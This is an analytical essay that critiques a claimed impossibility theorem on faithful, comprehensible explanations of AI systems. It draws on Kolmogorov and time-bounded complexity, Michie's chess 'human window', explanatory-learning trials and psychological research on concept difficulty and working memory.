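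A 300-word answer has about 1,700 characters, or 11,900 bits at 7 bits per character. The case most favourable to the theorem is an incompressible answer that the model is certain of. The inequality then requires an explanation of at most 1,700 characters, which takes a minute and a quarter to read. If the explanation may use any Unicode character, L rises to 32 and the requirement falls to about 370 characters.

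Realistic answers require less because English is compressible and a good model is rarely certain of the exact wording. If the answer has 400 tokens and the model typically gives each token a probability of 1/4, the log-perplexity is 800 bits, which is subtracted from the bound. Even an output of 100,000 words could require at most seven hours of reading.

The bound can be longer for images. An image of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels at 24 bits per pixel has about 25 million bits, which would take 55 hours to read and is about a hundred times the pi record. The theorem could therefore have some force for images if the limit is based on memory, but not if it is a year's reading. The true bound is again lower, because images are compressible and random variation between pixels raises both the complexity and the log-perplexity.

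The constant c weakens the bound further because it includes the length of the interpreter. The published proof subtracts that length three times, though subtracting it once would be enough. An interpreter that understands English needs at least a vocabulary, and a list of 10,000 words at 4.6 letters each takes about 322,000 bits. That is 27 times the bound for the 300-word answer, so with this interpreter the inequality doesn't constrain the answer. Building the vocabulary into the machine that defines C would shrink the constant, but it would also shrink the complexity of English answers.

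If a system always gives the same answer to the same prompt, it is easy to write an explanation of a single answer that is about the required length. It consists of the statement "for this prompt, the system outputs the following text" and the text itself. This meets the definition of complete faithfulness and takes about a minute to read, but it explains nothing. The impossibility claim is therefore trivially false for explanations of single answers from such a system.

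An explanation of a system that chooses its answers at random must give the probability of every possible answer, not just quote one. That may well take billions of bits, but the inequality cannot prove it. Suppose the correct output is always a new series of 10,000 coin tosses. Nearly every series has a complexity of about 10,000 bits. The best possible model gives all series equal probability, so its log-perplexity is also 10,000 bits, and the two terms cancel in the inequality. One sentence explains this model completely. By the theorem's measure it performs badly, although no model could do better.

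The same cancellation limits the bound in general. The entropy of an environment is the lowest average log-perplexity that any model can reach in it. According to *Lecture notes on descriptional complexity and randomness*, the average complexity of the outputs exceeds the entropy by at most about K(P), the length of the shortest description of the environment's distribution. So on average, the inequality cannot require an explanation to be much longer than K(P).

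Suzuki and Wang acknowledge that replacing complexity with entropy would leave no bound on explanations. They respond with an example in which the gap between the two is arbitrarily large, an environment that always requires the same incompressible string. This gap is familiar from *Shannon Information and Kolmogorov Complexity*, where Grünwald and Vitányi (2004) note that a source with only two messages has at most one bit of entropy, however complex the messages are. But a system that always prints the same string is the "I am an AI" chatbot with a longer message. A faithful explanation of it has to be long even though there is hardly anything about it to understand.

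We can get a stronger bound by treating many prompts as one input and all their answers as one output. The definitions allow this, although the paper says only that an explanation covering all inputs must be about as long as the longest one needed for a single input. Suppose a system correctly gives the random ten-digit telephone numbers of ten million people. Each number contains about 33 bits, so any completely faithful explanation of the whole system must contain at least about 332 million bits, which would take a month of non-stop reading.

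This version has content, because its requirement does not apply to a system whose answers follow a short rule. But the bound depends only on how many facts the system stores. A program that looks up numbers in a table is easy to understand, yet its bound would be the same as that of a tangled network that stored the same numbers and that nobody could follow.

### Adding internal states to the output

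Suzuki and Wang remark that their theorem also covers the inside of a system if one appends the values of its internal states to its output. This increases the maximum that the inequality can force. In a model with 32 layers that represents each token by 4,096 numbers of 16 bits, the states take up about 2.1 million bits per token. For a 400-token answer, that is about 840 million bits, which would take two and a half months to read.

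The environment contains correct answers but no correct internal states. The natural way to supply them is to use the model's own outputs and states as the standard, but this removes two of the four conditions. The model then performs as well as possible by definition, and the complexity of the environment becomes the complexity of the model. The remaining claim is that an explanation from which one can recompute the model's states must contain the information in those states. This is close to Rao's theorem, and it no longer connects explanation length to the difficulty of the task.

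Exact agreement with the states is also a poor test of understanding. Suppose an engineer adds a million random 16-bit constants to a network that computes parity, and no other part of the network uses them. An exact explanation of the states now has to include about 16 million more bits. The sentence "the added numbers do nothing" fails the test because it omits their values, but it is enough to predict that changing them won't affect the output. A perfect record of the states in ordinary runs, however, may not be enough to predict what happens when someone intervenes.

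### The demand for exactness

The theorem applies only to explanations that recover every probability to any desired precision, so it doesn't cover an explanation that is off by one part in a billion on a single answer. Suzuki and Wang leave inexact explanations to future work, and the result for these depends heavily on how one relaxes the definition.

For a model that spreads its probability thinly over many answers, the impossibility claim becomes trivially false if we accept any explanation whose probabilities are within 1/1,000 of the true ones. The 400-token answer above has a probability of 2^(−800), and every other complete answer from such a model is also far less likely than 1/1,000. The statement "every answer has probability zero" is therefore within the tolerance.

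A better option is to treat an inexact explanation as an exact explanation of a simpler model, since the theorem applies to that model too. If the simpler model's average log-perplexity is d bits higher than the original's, the required length falls by d bits. In the telephone example, an explanation could omit the numbers of everyone in the second half of the alphabet and describe them as random. It would be about 166 million bits shorter, and its predictions would be worse by the same number of bits. Suzuki and Wang note that a simpler substitute model can have a faithful explanation but performs worse, and the inequality quantifies this tradeoff.

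This makes the bound more robust than the word "completely" suggests, but it doesn't support a strong conclusion for governance. The paper sensibly recommends explaining the parts of a system's behaviour that matter for its use. A person who wants to know why a bank's system refused a loan doesn't need the exact probability of every letter it might have written, and the theorem doesn't rule out a short, accurate explanation of the refusal.

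### An environment whose complexity nobody can compute

The theorem also requires correct outputs to be more complex than the model's log-perplexity can account for. Suzuki and Wang see little hope of ever computing this complexity, because Kolmogorov complexity is uncomputable and nobody knows the true distribution of good answers to everything people ask.

In their talk, Suzuki and Wang call it a hypothesis that no short program can produce good text. Their evidence is that text generation performed poorly until large language models arrived. I find the hypothesis plausible because good answers depend on many facts about the world that can't be derived from a short rule. The history is weaker evidence, because people might have failed to find a short program even if one existed.

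Some hard tasks have simple environments in this sense, because C(y | x) ignores running time. Suppose a system always finds the correct prime factors of 600-digit numbers. A program of about ten lines that tries every divisor in turn gives the same answers. By the definition, this program is a completely faithful explanation of the system's outputs. Anyone could read it, but a person using it to predict a single answer might have to do 10^300 divisions.

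## Adding a limit on the work of following an explanation

The ten-line factoring program would meet any sensible limit on length, but nobody could use it by hand to factor a 600-digit number. A second limit, on the number of steps needed to get from an explanation to an answer, would exclude it. In "A Theory of Advice" (1977), Donald Michie, a British pioneer of machine learning, used the example of perfect chess play to show why length and number of steps both matter.

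### Perfect chess on a page or in a table

A program can play chess perfectly by brute force. It follows every possible game to its end, then works backwards to find the best move. Michie put the length of such a program at about 10^4 bits, roughly a page of text, and its running time at more than 10^90 years. The alternative is a table that lists the best move for every position. Looking up a move is fast, because repeated halving finds any row in a sorted table of 10^45 rows in about 150 steps. But the table takes up between 10^45 and 10^50 bits.

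If the program and the table choose between equally good moves in the same way, they compute the same function, so they have the same Kolmogorov complexity and are equally faithful to a machine that plays perfectly. The program counts as an explanation of that machine under a limit on length alone, and the table counts as one under a limit on time alone, though neither would help a player see why a particular move is good.

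### The human window

In small endgames both extremes are practical. Kenneth Thompson of Bell Laboratories built a complete table for king and queen against king and rook, which has about four million positions. *Human Window on the World* (Michie, 1985) recounts that he worked backwards, finding for every position which best move would have led to it. At a conference in Toronto in 1977, two International Masters, Hans Berliner and Lawrence Day, played the queen's side against the table. Chess masters can ordinarily win this ending against any human opponent, but these two repeatedly failed. They wanted to know the ideas behind the table's defence, but the table contained none.

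Michie (1982), in *Experiments on the Mechanization of Game-learning*, treats intelligibility to the user as a goal of machine learning, alongside accurate and economical information. He called the region where programs meet this goal the human window. Van Emden and Vellino, in *From Chinese Room to Human Window*, describe it as the region where programs are both human-intelligible, meaning a person can see how what the program does serves the goal, and human-executable, meaning a person can carry it out.

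The brute-force program contains little more than the rules of chess, so it is intelligible, but people can't execute it because their short-term memory fails after a few layers of moves and countermoves. Thompson's table is executable, since anyone could look up moves in it like numbers in a telephone directory, but it gives no reasons for the moves and so isn't intelligible.

There are two ways to get a program between these extremes. A programmer can start from the table, group the positions that call for the same move, and replace each group with a rule about features of the position. Or a chess expert can divide the endgame into stages, each with its own goal, so that the program only has to search to the end of the current stage. This saves work because search trees grow exponentially with depth. With ten legal moves at every turn, a search 30 turns ahead has to follow 10^30 lines of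 play, while a search of one five-turn stage, of which there would be six, follows only 100,000.

Van Emden and Vellino place both kinds of program in the human window because of the programs' form, but they report no test of whether a person could play from one. The games in Toronto are a reason for caution, because the masters' concepts for this ending, which people can learn and use, weren't good enough to beat a perfect defence. A strategy that is executable, intelligible and perfect may or may not exist.

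An impossibility proof needs a condition that every comprehensible explanation meets, and it is also doubtful that executability is one. Programmers understand the factoring program without being able to carry it out on large numbers. If a theorem counts that program as incomprehensible, its conclusion applies only to a narrower kind of understanding, the ability to follow the system's steps to a particular decision.

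For some purposes, this narrower kind matters most. Van Emden and Vellino retell a 1970s case that Michie used. The steel company Hoogovens put a rolling mill under computer control and kept human operators to override it. The operators couldn't make sense of the mill's behaviour. They were tempted to intervene when the computer was working well, and once they learned to stand back, they failed to intervene when they should have.

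### Time-bounded complexity

Time-bounded Kolmogorov complexity expresses the two limits in one definition. It is the length of the shortest program that computes a function g and gives each answer within t steps:

K^t(g) = min { |p| : U(p, x) = g(x) within t steps, for every input x }

Lowering t can only raise K^t or leave it unchanged, because fewer programs finish within the limit. For perfect chess, K^t is at most about 10^4 bits if t is large enough for the full search, and at most about 10^50 bits if t allows only a look-up. Nobody knows how K^t changes between those two values of t. A person could carry out a short program for perfect chess only if K^t is small for some t that a person can manage.

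Unlike plain Kolmogorov complexity, K^t is computable when the function has finitely many inputs. One can run every program up to a given length for t steps on each input and check whether any gets every answer right. If none does, the failed runs prove that K^t exceeds that length. So Chaitin's theorem is not an obstacle here, though it is for Rao's threshold. The search is still infeasible in practice, since there are 2^10,000 programs of 10,000 bits.

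The choice of machine matters more once steps are limited, because switching machines can also multiply the number of steps by a factor that may grow slowly with t. A threshold for people would therefore need a fixed list of what counts as one step, as well as a fixed language.

Leonid Levin combined length and time in a single number, the minimum over all programs of

|p| + log₂ t

The logarithm in Levin's measure suits a machine that has to search for the right program. Each extra bit of length doubles the number of candidates, so it lengthens the search as much as doubling the running time does. For a person following an explanation, the work grows with the number of steps, not its logarithm. At a billion steps a second, 10^90 years is about 3 × 10^106 steps, and the logarithm of that is only 354. Brute-force chess therefore measures about 10,354 bits, against at least 10^45 for the table.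 A limit on Levin's measure would rule out almost nothing beyond what a limit on length already does, so a comprehensibility premise needs a separate limit on steps, as in K^t.

### Logical depth

Charles Bennett's logical depth measures how long an object's short descriptions take to run. In one common version, the depth of a file at significance level s is the shortest running time of any program that prints the file and is at most s bits longer than the shortest such program. A file of a million zeros is shallow, because a short loop prints it quickly. A file of random digits is also shallow, because its shortest description is little more than the digits themselves, which are quick to copy. A deep file has a short description, but its shortest description and all those nearly as short take a long time to run.

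If a file's depth at significance s is greater than t, any program that prints it within t steps is more than s bits longer than the shortest one. Depth therefore shows how much longer a program must be to run faster. If an object is shallow, some nearly shortest description is also fast, so the limits on length and time don't conflict. A theorem that uses both limits is more informative about deep objects.

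### A network trained by self-play

A short training script can reproduce a network that, like AlphaZero, learns a game only by playing against itself. The script must specify the training code, the random-number generator's starting value, and the order and rounding of every arithmetic operation. Computers round their results, so in ordinary double precision, adding 0.1 and 0.2 and then 0.3 gives a slightly different number from adding 0.2 and 0.3 and then 0.1. Over a long training run, such differences can change the final weights.

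Suppose all this takes a million bits, the finished network has 20 million weights of 16 bits each, and training takes 10^22 operations. The weights then take up 320 million bits, more than 300 times as many as the script. A person could read the script in about two hours.

A length limit of a million bits would, on its own, allow this script, and the impossibility claim would again be trivially false. A limit on steps rules the script out, because a person doing one operation a second would need about 300 trillion years to get from it to the first move. Levin's measure would still allow the script, because it adds only the logarithm of the number of steps, and the logarithm of 10^22 is only 73 bits. The limit must also count the person's own steps, not a computer's. Otherwise the person could have a machine do the training and then read off the moves, which requires no understanding.

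The weights are an alternative explanation, much longer than the script but much faster to use. In a simple network that uses each weight once, one evaluation takes 20 million multiplications and about as many additions. A person could read the weights in a month and work out one evaluation in about fifteen months. Limits of a lifetime would therefore exclude the script but admit the weights, while limits of a week's reading and a week's calculation would exclude both.

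With both of these candidates ruled out, the impossibility claim depends on whether some other program is short, fast and faithful to the network. If faithfulness means agreeing with the network's moves, such a program exists for a network that has learned to play noughts and crosses perfectly, because a few rules are enough to play the game. Nobody knows whether one exists for a network that plays chess. If the training script is close to the shortest program that prints the weights, the depth of the weights can't be much greater than the script's running time. It could be far less, because no known method rules out a different program of similar length that produces them much faster.

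The joint limit therefore makes the claim nontrivial for trained networks, but it still allows some useless explanations. If the random network from earlier had only 10,000 weights, about twenty lines of code would still describe it exactly, and a patient person could generate the weights and compute an output by hand in a few days. That person would then know the output but would understand no better why the network produced it.

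### The cognitive window

In *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning*, Ai, Muggleton and colleagues (2020) turned the idea of a window into two calculable bounds and tested them on people. Their explanations were game strategies that a program had learned as logical rules, presented as text and pictures.

They extended a 2018 measure of comprehension by Muggleton and colleagues to define the explanatory effect. Some people study examples of a task, and others also study an explanation based on the learned rules. Everyone then answers new questions. The explanatory effect is

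E = (mean accuracy with the explanation) − (mean accuracy without it)

An explanation is beneficial if E is positive and harmful if E is negative. By this definition, a correct explanation can be harmful.

The rules for winning at noughts and crosses use the idea of a pair, which is two marks by one player in a line whose third square is empty. A player wins in one move by completing a line. A player wins in two by making a move that leaves them with two pairs and their opponent with none, because the opponent can block only one pair. A player wins in three by making a move that leaves them with exactly one pair and lets them win in two after the opponent blocks it.

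One bound concerns learning. Ai and colleagues model a learner as someone who searches through possible sets of rules. Each rule follows one of m templates and has a conclusion and at most j conditions, and the learner fills each of these 1 + j places with one of p terms. There are then at most m × p^(1+j) possible rules. If everyone in a group can comprehend up to n rules, the largest space the group can search is

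B = m^n × p^((1+j)n)

The conjecture is that an explanation is harmful when the space of rule sets it belongs to is larger than B.

This game has four templates, two conditions and two terms, one for making a move and one for counting pairs, which allow 32 possible rules. A group that can manage four rules can search 32^4, or about a million, rule sets, while a seven-rule strategy belongs to a space of about 34 billion. Because the templates and terms are the same on both sides of the comparison, the bound only checks whether the explanation has more than n rules and doesn't measure mental search.

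The other bound is on the work of applying the rules, which Ai and colleagues measure by counting symbols. A variable counts as 1, a constant as 1 for each character, and a statement as 1 plus the total for its parts. A board therefore counts as 10, with 1 for the board and 1 for each square. The work of answering a question is the total for all the statements evaluated along the way. Finding one legal move, for example, comes to 34, made up of 12 for the question, 21 for the statement linking the old board to the new one, and 1 for the final "true".

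According to the conjecture, an explanation can be beneficial only if using it takes less work than using a solution built from as few basic terms as possible. In noughts and crosses, that solution contains only terms for making a move and recognising a win, so a player using it has to look ahead through the opponent's replies. Counting pairs is a shortcut because it lets a player recognise a coming win from a single board.

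Together, the bounds predict a different effect for each kind of position. For one-move wins, the explanation saves no work, so it should not help. For two-move wins, the explanation is short and saves work, so it can help. The strategy for three-move wins also saves work, but it has seven rules when written out in full, so it should do harm.

### The trials with the Island Game

Explanations had no significant effect in trials with ordinary noughts and crosses. Ai and colleagues had expected that many people would already play it too well to improve, so they also built a disguised version called the Island Game. It has three islands with three territories each, and every territory carries symbols for one or more resources. A player wins by controlling a whole island or three territories with the same resource. The possible moves and wins correspond exactly to those of noughts and crosses,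 but the player doesn't see any lines.

Participants came from two samples, one of people with mixed backgrounds and one of students. In each, one group learned from examples alone, and another also saw text and pictures explaining why a move was right or wrong. All participants first learned the rules of the game and the idea of a pair. They then chose moves in 15 test positions, five for each kind of win, and practised on nine more with feedback on the right answer. Finally, they chose moves in 15 test positions that were rotated or reflected versions of the earlier ones.

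On two-move wins, people in the mixed sample did significantly better with explanations than without, but the students did not. On one-move wins, the explanations made no significant difference. On three-move wins, people who had studied the explanation did significantly worse than people who had worked from examples alone.

Participants also described in writing the strategy behind some of their moves. The researchers rated an answer as high quality if it covered all the elements of the learned rule unambiguously and in the right order, or put them in the correct causal relation. For two-move wins, 9 of 23 answers from students given explanations met this standard, against 1 of 9 from students without them. In the mixed sample, 2 of 37 answers from participants given explanations met it, and 1 of 33 from those without. For three-move wins, none of the 86 answers across all groups met it.

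Ai and colleagues attribute the harm to partial learning. People who take in only some of the rules may play worse than people who work things out for themselves. In one example, the researchers inferred from a participant's move that the participant was trying to make a pair instead of taking an immediate win.

The result for three-move wins is the most interesting for theorems about explanation, because the harmful explanation was correct, short and took less computation to apply than plain search. But it only weakly supports the bound on rules. The researchers estimated n from these same participants' written answers, at two rules for the mixed sample and four for the students, rather than fixing it in advance with a separate experiment. Only one strategy was above the threshold, so the data can't show whether harm begins at five rules or seven. Three-move wins are also harder for reasons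 other than the number of rules, because the player has to think further ahead.

The evidence for the bound on work is weaker still. Ai and colleagues take the lack of a significant benefit on one-move wins as confirmation that explanations don't help unless they save work. But a trial can miss a real benefit, especially a small one, and completing a line in one move leaves little to explain. Ai and colleagues acknowledge that their groups differed greatly in size, which limits the consistency of the statistics.

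### The order of teaching

A later experiment suggests that the limit depends on what a person has just learned. Ai, Langer and colleagues (2022), in *Explanatory machine learning for sequential human teaching*, taught people to merge two ordered rows of fruit into one and to sort an unordered row, using a balance that compares two fruits at a time. Merging is a step in merge sort, an efficient sorting method. In the learned program, sorting takes three rules if merging is available as a single operation and five if it isn't.

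The researchers recruited 124 people online and analysed the 79 whose scores on a reasoning test were within one standard deviation of the mean. Four groups of about 20 learned merging or sorting first, with or without explanations of merging. They scored each answer by how closely its order matched the correct one.

People who learned merging first scored significantly higher on the final sorting test (F = 10.4, p = 0.001). The explanations had no significant effect on merging or sorting scores, nor did they significantly change the effect of the order. The paper says that explanations of merging help people understand sorting better, but these scores don't support that claim, so it has to rest on the paper's analysis of people's strategies.

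The effect of order may have a simpler cause. Every group took the sorting test last, so people who learned merging first had practised sorting just before the test. The others had done the merging tasks in between and may have forgotten some of what they had learned about sorting. The experiment can't separate this from the benefit of learning a building block first. Merge sort also remained rare. It accounted for 10% of sorting attempts in the test, up from 2.5% in training, in the group that learned merging first without explanations, and for only 2.5% in the group with explanations.

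### From small games to a general premise

These trials measure what people learn from a brief lesson, but an impossibility theorem about AI needs a limit that holds however long people study. If the limit were four rules, the three-move strategy would count as incomprehensible. Yet Ai and colleagues disguised noughts and crosses because they expected many people to know it well enough to play perfectly. A four-rule limit therefore excludes things people can comprehend, and an impossibility result based on it would be trivially true of any system that needs a fifth rule.

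The game is also too small to show where the real limits lie. Noughts and crosses has 5,478 positions, so a person could read a complete table of them in about an hour and a half at one row per second. The trials don't show how many rules a chess master or an engineer could handle after ten years of practice, or whether counting rules is the right way to measure what such people can follow.

The trials support the more modest claim that a correct and fairly short explanation can leave people worse at a task than no explanation. That counts against treating shortness as sufficient for comprehension, as Rao does when he calls a regulatory requirement feasible. But an impossibility proof needs a necessary condition for comprehension, which the trials don't supply. A limit on steps is easier to defend as that condition if it is based on arithmetic, such as the 300 trillion years a person would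 need to run the training script, than if it is based on scores after a short lesson.

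## What psychology measures: concept difficulty and working memory

A comprehension threshold in bits would need a description of the language in which people build up concepts. Psychologists have looked for that language by measuring which concepts people find hard to learn. They have also measured how many things a person can keep in mind at once, and machine-learning researchers often use those figures when they need a limit on the size of an explanation.

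### Learning to recognise amoebas

*Minimization of Boolean complexity in human concept learning* (Feldman, 2000) tests whether a concept is harder to learn when its shortest description is longer. It uses Boolean concepts, which combine yes-or-no features with "and", "or" and "not". The Boolean complexity of a concept is the number of features in its shortest formula, counting every repetition. "Red and square, or red and not square" shortens to "red", so its complexity is 1. "Red and square, or not red and not square" has no shorter equivalent, so its complexity is 4.

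The objects were drawings of amoebas, whose nuclei varied in shape, size, shading and number. For each concept, a screen showed every possible amoeba, with the members of an invented species in the upper half and the others in the lower half. Participants had 10 to 20 seconds to study it. They then saw the amoebas one at a time and said whether each belonged to the species. Between them, the 215 participants covered 41 types of concept. Most types came in two versions, with the species as either the smaller or the larger of the two groups.

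Accuracy fell steadily as complexity rose, and it was higher when the species was the smaller group. These two factors explained about half of the variance in accuracy. Feldman divided the concepts into six families, and complexity alone explained between 37% and 98% of the variance within each family. However, two of the families contain only three types each, which makes a close fit easy.

Chater (2000), in *The logic of human learning*, called this an important result in the restricted domain of Boolean concepts and asked how far it might generalise. Fass and Feldman (2002), in *Categorization Under Complexity*, found that description length also accounted well for how people learn two-dimensional categories, both regular and irregular.

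The amoeba experiment has two drawbacks for a theorem about explanations. First, participants had at most 20 seconds to find the rule themselves, and a person who fails at that may still understand the rule as soon as someone states it. Second, accuracy declined gradually, so the data don't show a level of complexity at which comprehension stops.

### Rival measures of difficulty

Feldman's most striking evidence came from six types of concept that Roger Shepard, Carl Hovland and Herbert Jenkins studied in 1961. The objects have three two-valued features, and each concept includes four of the eight possible objects. People find type I easiest, then type II, then types III, IV and V, which are about equally hard, and type VI hardest. Feldman's formulas for the six types have lengths of 1, 4, 6, 6, 6 and 10, which match this order.

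But Feldman found the formulas by approximate methods, and two of them are not the shortest possible. Type III, for example, has a formula of length 4. The psychologist Ronaldo Vigo pointed out in 2006 that with the shorter formulas, length no longer matches difficulty as well, because type III has the same length as type II, even though people find type II easier.

Vigo later proposed a measure that doesn't use logical formulas. For each feature, Vigo finds the share of a category's members that would still belong to the category if that feature were reversed. The measure is the square root of the sum of the squared shares. A higher value means an easier concept.

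Geoffrey Goodwin and Philip Johnson-Laird propose instead that people represent a concept as a list of possibilities, leaving out features that don't matter, and that concepts with longer lists are harder. The table shows these measures for the six types, with a, b and c as the features.

| Type | A rule of this type | Feldman's length | Shortest length | Vigo's measure | Possibilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
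| I | not a | 1 | 1 | 1.41 | 1 |
| II | both a and b, or neither | 4 | 4 | 1.00 | 2 |
| III | neither a nor c, or c without b | 6 | 4 | 0.87 | 2 |
| IV | at most one of the three | 6 | 5 | 0.87 | 3 |
| V | not a and not both b and c, or all three | 6 | 6 | 0.71 | 3 |
| VI | an even number of the three | 10 | 10 | 0 | 4 |

Vigo's measure follows the human order best, but all the measures rank type VI, the parity of three bits, as the hardest. A theorem of V. M. Khrapchenko implies that any formula for 20-bit parity that uses only "and", "or" and "not" must contain at least 400 occurrences of features. Yet the rule "the number of ones is odd" is easy to understand when someone explains it, even though it is hard to discover from a screen of amoebas.

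### Which operations people use

The length of a formula depends on the operations it may use. Piantadosi, Tenenbaum and Goodman (2016), in *The Logical Primitives of Thought*, give the example of "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two statements is true. With only "and", "or" and "not", "red or square, but not both" takes a longer formula than "red or square". If people had "exclusive or" as a basic operation, the two formulas would be equally long, and the two concepts should be equally easy to learn. Differences in how hard concepts are to learn are therefore evidence about which basic operations people have.

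Piantadosi and colleagues used this idea to compare whole languages. They taught people more than 100 concepts by showing them sets of objects and asking which objects in each set fit the concept. Some concepts were Boolean, such as "red or green". Others depended on the rest of the set, such as "there is another object with the same shape". The researchers then modeled a learner with imperfect memory, gave the model different sets of basic operations, and checked which operations best reproduced people's answers as they learned.

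A single operation, "not both", can express every Boolean concept, but a richer set with redundant operations fitted people's answers better. The best-fitting set also included statements about all or some objects, but not about all or some collections of objects. Piantadosi and colleagues note that their participants were adults, who may have learned some of their basic operations when they were younger. They also accept that much human thinking doesn't use logical rules.

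In *A theory of memory for binary sequences* (2021), Planton, van Kerkoerle and colleagues proposed a language for a different task, remembering sequences of two tones. The language has instructions for keeping the same tone, switching to the other one, and repeating any pattern a given number of times, including a pattern that already contains repetitions. AAABBB and AAABBBAAABBB have equally complex descriptions in this language, although the second is twice as long.

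Participants heard a sequence many times and tried to notice when one of its tones was wrong. For ten sequences of 16 tones, the complexity of the shortest description correlated at 0.94 with people's ratings of complexity and at 0.98 with a combined score for slowness and errors. For sequences of 12 tones, the correlations were 0.61 and 0.63. For sequences of six tones, complexity had no significant effect. Planton and colleagues had expected complexity to matter less for short sequences, because people can store these without compressing them. *Brain-imaging evidence for compression of binary sound sequences in human memory* (Al Roumi, Planton and colleagues, 2023) followed up this work with recordings of brain activity.

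These results show that some choices of language are unrealistic. No person, for example, has a whole trained network available as a basic operation. But the experiments don't identify a single language to use, which Kolmogorov complexity also leaves unspecified. Feldman's formulas have no operation for "repeat", and the language for tones has none for "or". People can also learn new operations, and each one shortens the description of every concept that uses it.

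For universal machines, the invariance theorem limits the effect of such a change to a fixed number of bits, but the theorem doesn't apply to these languages because they can't express every program. Planton and colleagues point out that this limitation is useful because it makes complexity computable. Adding exclusive or to Feldman's operations shortens the formula for 20-bit parity from at least 400 mentions of features to 20, and for 40-bit parity from at least 1,600 to 40. The difference grows without limit as the number of bits increases. A threshold based on the original operations would therefore exclude functions that people understand.

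### Seven items or four

Working memory is the small store in which people hold and manipulate information for a few seconds. Its limits seem to offer a threshold that doesn't depend on a language. In 1956 the psychologist George Miller put the span of immediate memory at about seven items. The online essay *One Minute Every Moment* recounts that Miller noticed this number hardly depends on what the items are.

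The working memory limit, measured in bits, depends on what is being remembered. A random digit contains about 3.3 bits, so seven digits contain about 23. A word drawn at random from a list of 1,000 contains about ten bits. Zhong, Katkov and Tsodyks (2024), in *Hierarchical Working Memory and a New Magic Number*, report that people start to make mistakes on lists of five random words, so they can usually manage four, or about 40 bits.

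Nelson Cowan argued in 2001 that the true capacity of working memory is about four items when people cannot rehearse or group them. The number is still in dispute. In *Modelling Working Memory Capacity*, Morra, Patella and Muscella (2024) ran five experiments comparing Cowan's model with Juan Pascual-Leone's seven-unit model, and they say that how to assess the limit is debated.

Ershova and Tarnow (2016) found an even lower figure in *A Precise Measure of Working Memory Reveals Subjects Difficulties Managing Limited Capacity*. They gave 193 Russian students lists of two-digit numbers chosen to be hard to group. The students recalled an average of 2.54 numbers from lists of three but only 2.38 from lists of four, so the researchers put the average capacity at three. Tarnow sells the test commercially.

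### How many variables can interact

To understand an explanation of a neural network, a reader has to see how its parts affect one another, not just remember them. *How many variables can humans process?* (Halford, Baker and colleagues, 2005) measured how many variables people can relate at once.

They used statistical interactions. If people prefer fresh cakes to frozen ones, and the preference is stronger for carrot cake than for chocolate cake, then freshness and flavour interact. In a three-way interaction, this difference in preference depends on a third variable, such as whether the cake has icing. A four-way interaction adds another variable in the same way.

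Thirty academics and graduate students experienced with this type of data completed sentences describing the interactions shown in bar charts of invented results. To equalize the amount of reading, the researchers compared a three-way problem with a pair of two-way problems that had the same number of bars. According to *How Much Can Your Mind Keep Track Of?* (2005), a news report on the study, the problems had to be unfamiliar because people would otherwise have broken them into manageable pieces.

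Accuracy and speed dropped significantly between three-way and four-way problems, and on five-way problems people did no better than chance. The University of Queensland's *How much information is too much information?* (2005) quotes one participant on the four-way problems: "Everything fell apart and I had to go back". Halford and his co-authors concluded that four variables are at the limit of human capacity.

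*Generating distant analogies facilitates relational integration* reports figures for each level up to four variables, from a later experiment with a similar task. Of 86 participants, 75 answered both problems correctly in the condition with pairs of two-way interactions, 65 did so for three-way interactions, 63 for pairs of three-way interactions, and 50 for four-way interactions. More than half of the participants got both four-way problems right, so performance declines gradually as variables are added, even without the help of chunks or paper.

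Halford, Cowan and Andrews (2007), in *Separating Cognitive Capacity from Knowledge*, propose that memory and reasoning have related limits, memory in the number of items people can keep active and reasoning in the number of relations between them. In the university's announcement, Halford went further and said that people could not understand a world with five dimensions. But mathematicians routinely prove theorems about spaces with five or five hundred dimensions, using notation that lets them treat the whole list of coordinates as a single object or work on one coordinate at a time.

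### The bounded user in machine learning

Machine learning researchers usually treat these numbers as a limit on the features in a model or the conditions in a rule. Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist who argues for building interpretable models from the start, cited Miller and Cowan in 2019 to support using models with few terms. Yampolskiy takes the same step when he argues from seven units of memory, and so do Ai and colleagues when they limit rules in their cognitive window.

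Barbiero, De Felice and colleagues (2026), in *The Standard Interpretable Model*, turn the idea into a formal premise. They define a "bounded formal user" as someone with a fixed vocabulary of concepts, a way of judging how far each concept applies to an object, and limited capacity for computation. A model is interpretable for this user if it meets three conditions:

- It uses each concept in the same sense as the user.
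- Its output depends on nothing except these concepts.
- It combines the concepts only in ways that the user can reason about.

They cite Miller for the user's limits and give the example of a rule with a thousand conditions joined by "and". Such a rule is well defined, but no human can meaningfully process it.

To make the condition about reasoning precise, Barbiero and his co-authors name a transformation and allow only functions that it leaves unchanged. In their main example, the transformation replaces the value of a function f at a point c with the average of its values on either side:

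f(c) = ½ [f(c + δ) + f(c − δ)] for every distance δ

Among continuous functions, only linear ones pass this test. A linear function adds up the concepts after multiplying each by a fixed weight.

The test depends on a function's shape, not its size. The square of a single number fails, although most people can follow it, while a weighted sum of a thousand concepts passes. One can choose a different transformation, including one that makes the output independent of particular concepts. Miller's limit motivates the general premise, but the premise doesn't specify how many concepts a person can handle.

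Barbiero and colleagues trained small interpretable language models with 623 concepts each. The models all count as meeting the condition about reasoning, because the step from concepts to words is linear. They also examined Steerling-8B, a language model with about 33,000 human-labeled concepts, and found that its predictions depend almost entirely on about 500 of them. They remark that even 500 are difficult for a person to inspect. When they cut the number to 16, the model predicted text less well.

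The paper concludes that a model can be both fully expressive and interpretable. To show that comprehensible models exist, it needs a condition that is sufficient for comprehension, but a linear function of 623 concepts may be far beyond what anyone can follow. The conclusion also relies on the residual, a component that supplies information the concepts miss. The language model that used concepts alone had more than ten times the perplexity of an ordinary model of similar size. Adding a residual closed most of this gap, but none of the three conditions makes the residual's contribution comprehensible.

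### What a chunk can hold

All these limits are measured in chunks. A chunk is a group of items that a person handles as one unit in working memory because of what they already know. Most people treat the letters CIA as one item, and a baker treats creaming butter, sugar and egg together as a single step.

Anyone can learn to pack more into a chunk. A person who learns to read each group of three binary digits, from 000 to 111, as a single digit from 0 to 7 can remember 21 binary digits as seven items. The holder of the record for memorising pi presumably has a working memory of ordinary size but has spent a long time building chunks.

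Chunks can also contain other chunks. Suppose we group the weights of a billion-weight network into fours, then group those groups into fours, and so on. After 15 levels we reach a single unit, and no unit has more than four parts. This works for any network, including one with random weights. So if people can form any chunks they like, a limit of four doesn't rule out any network.

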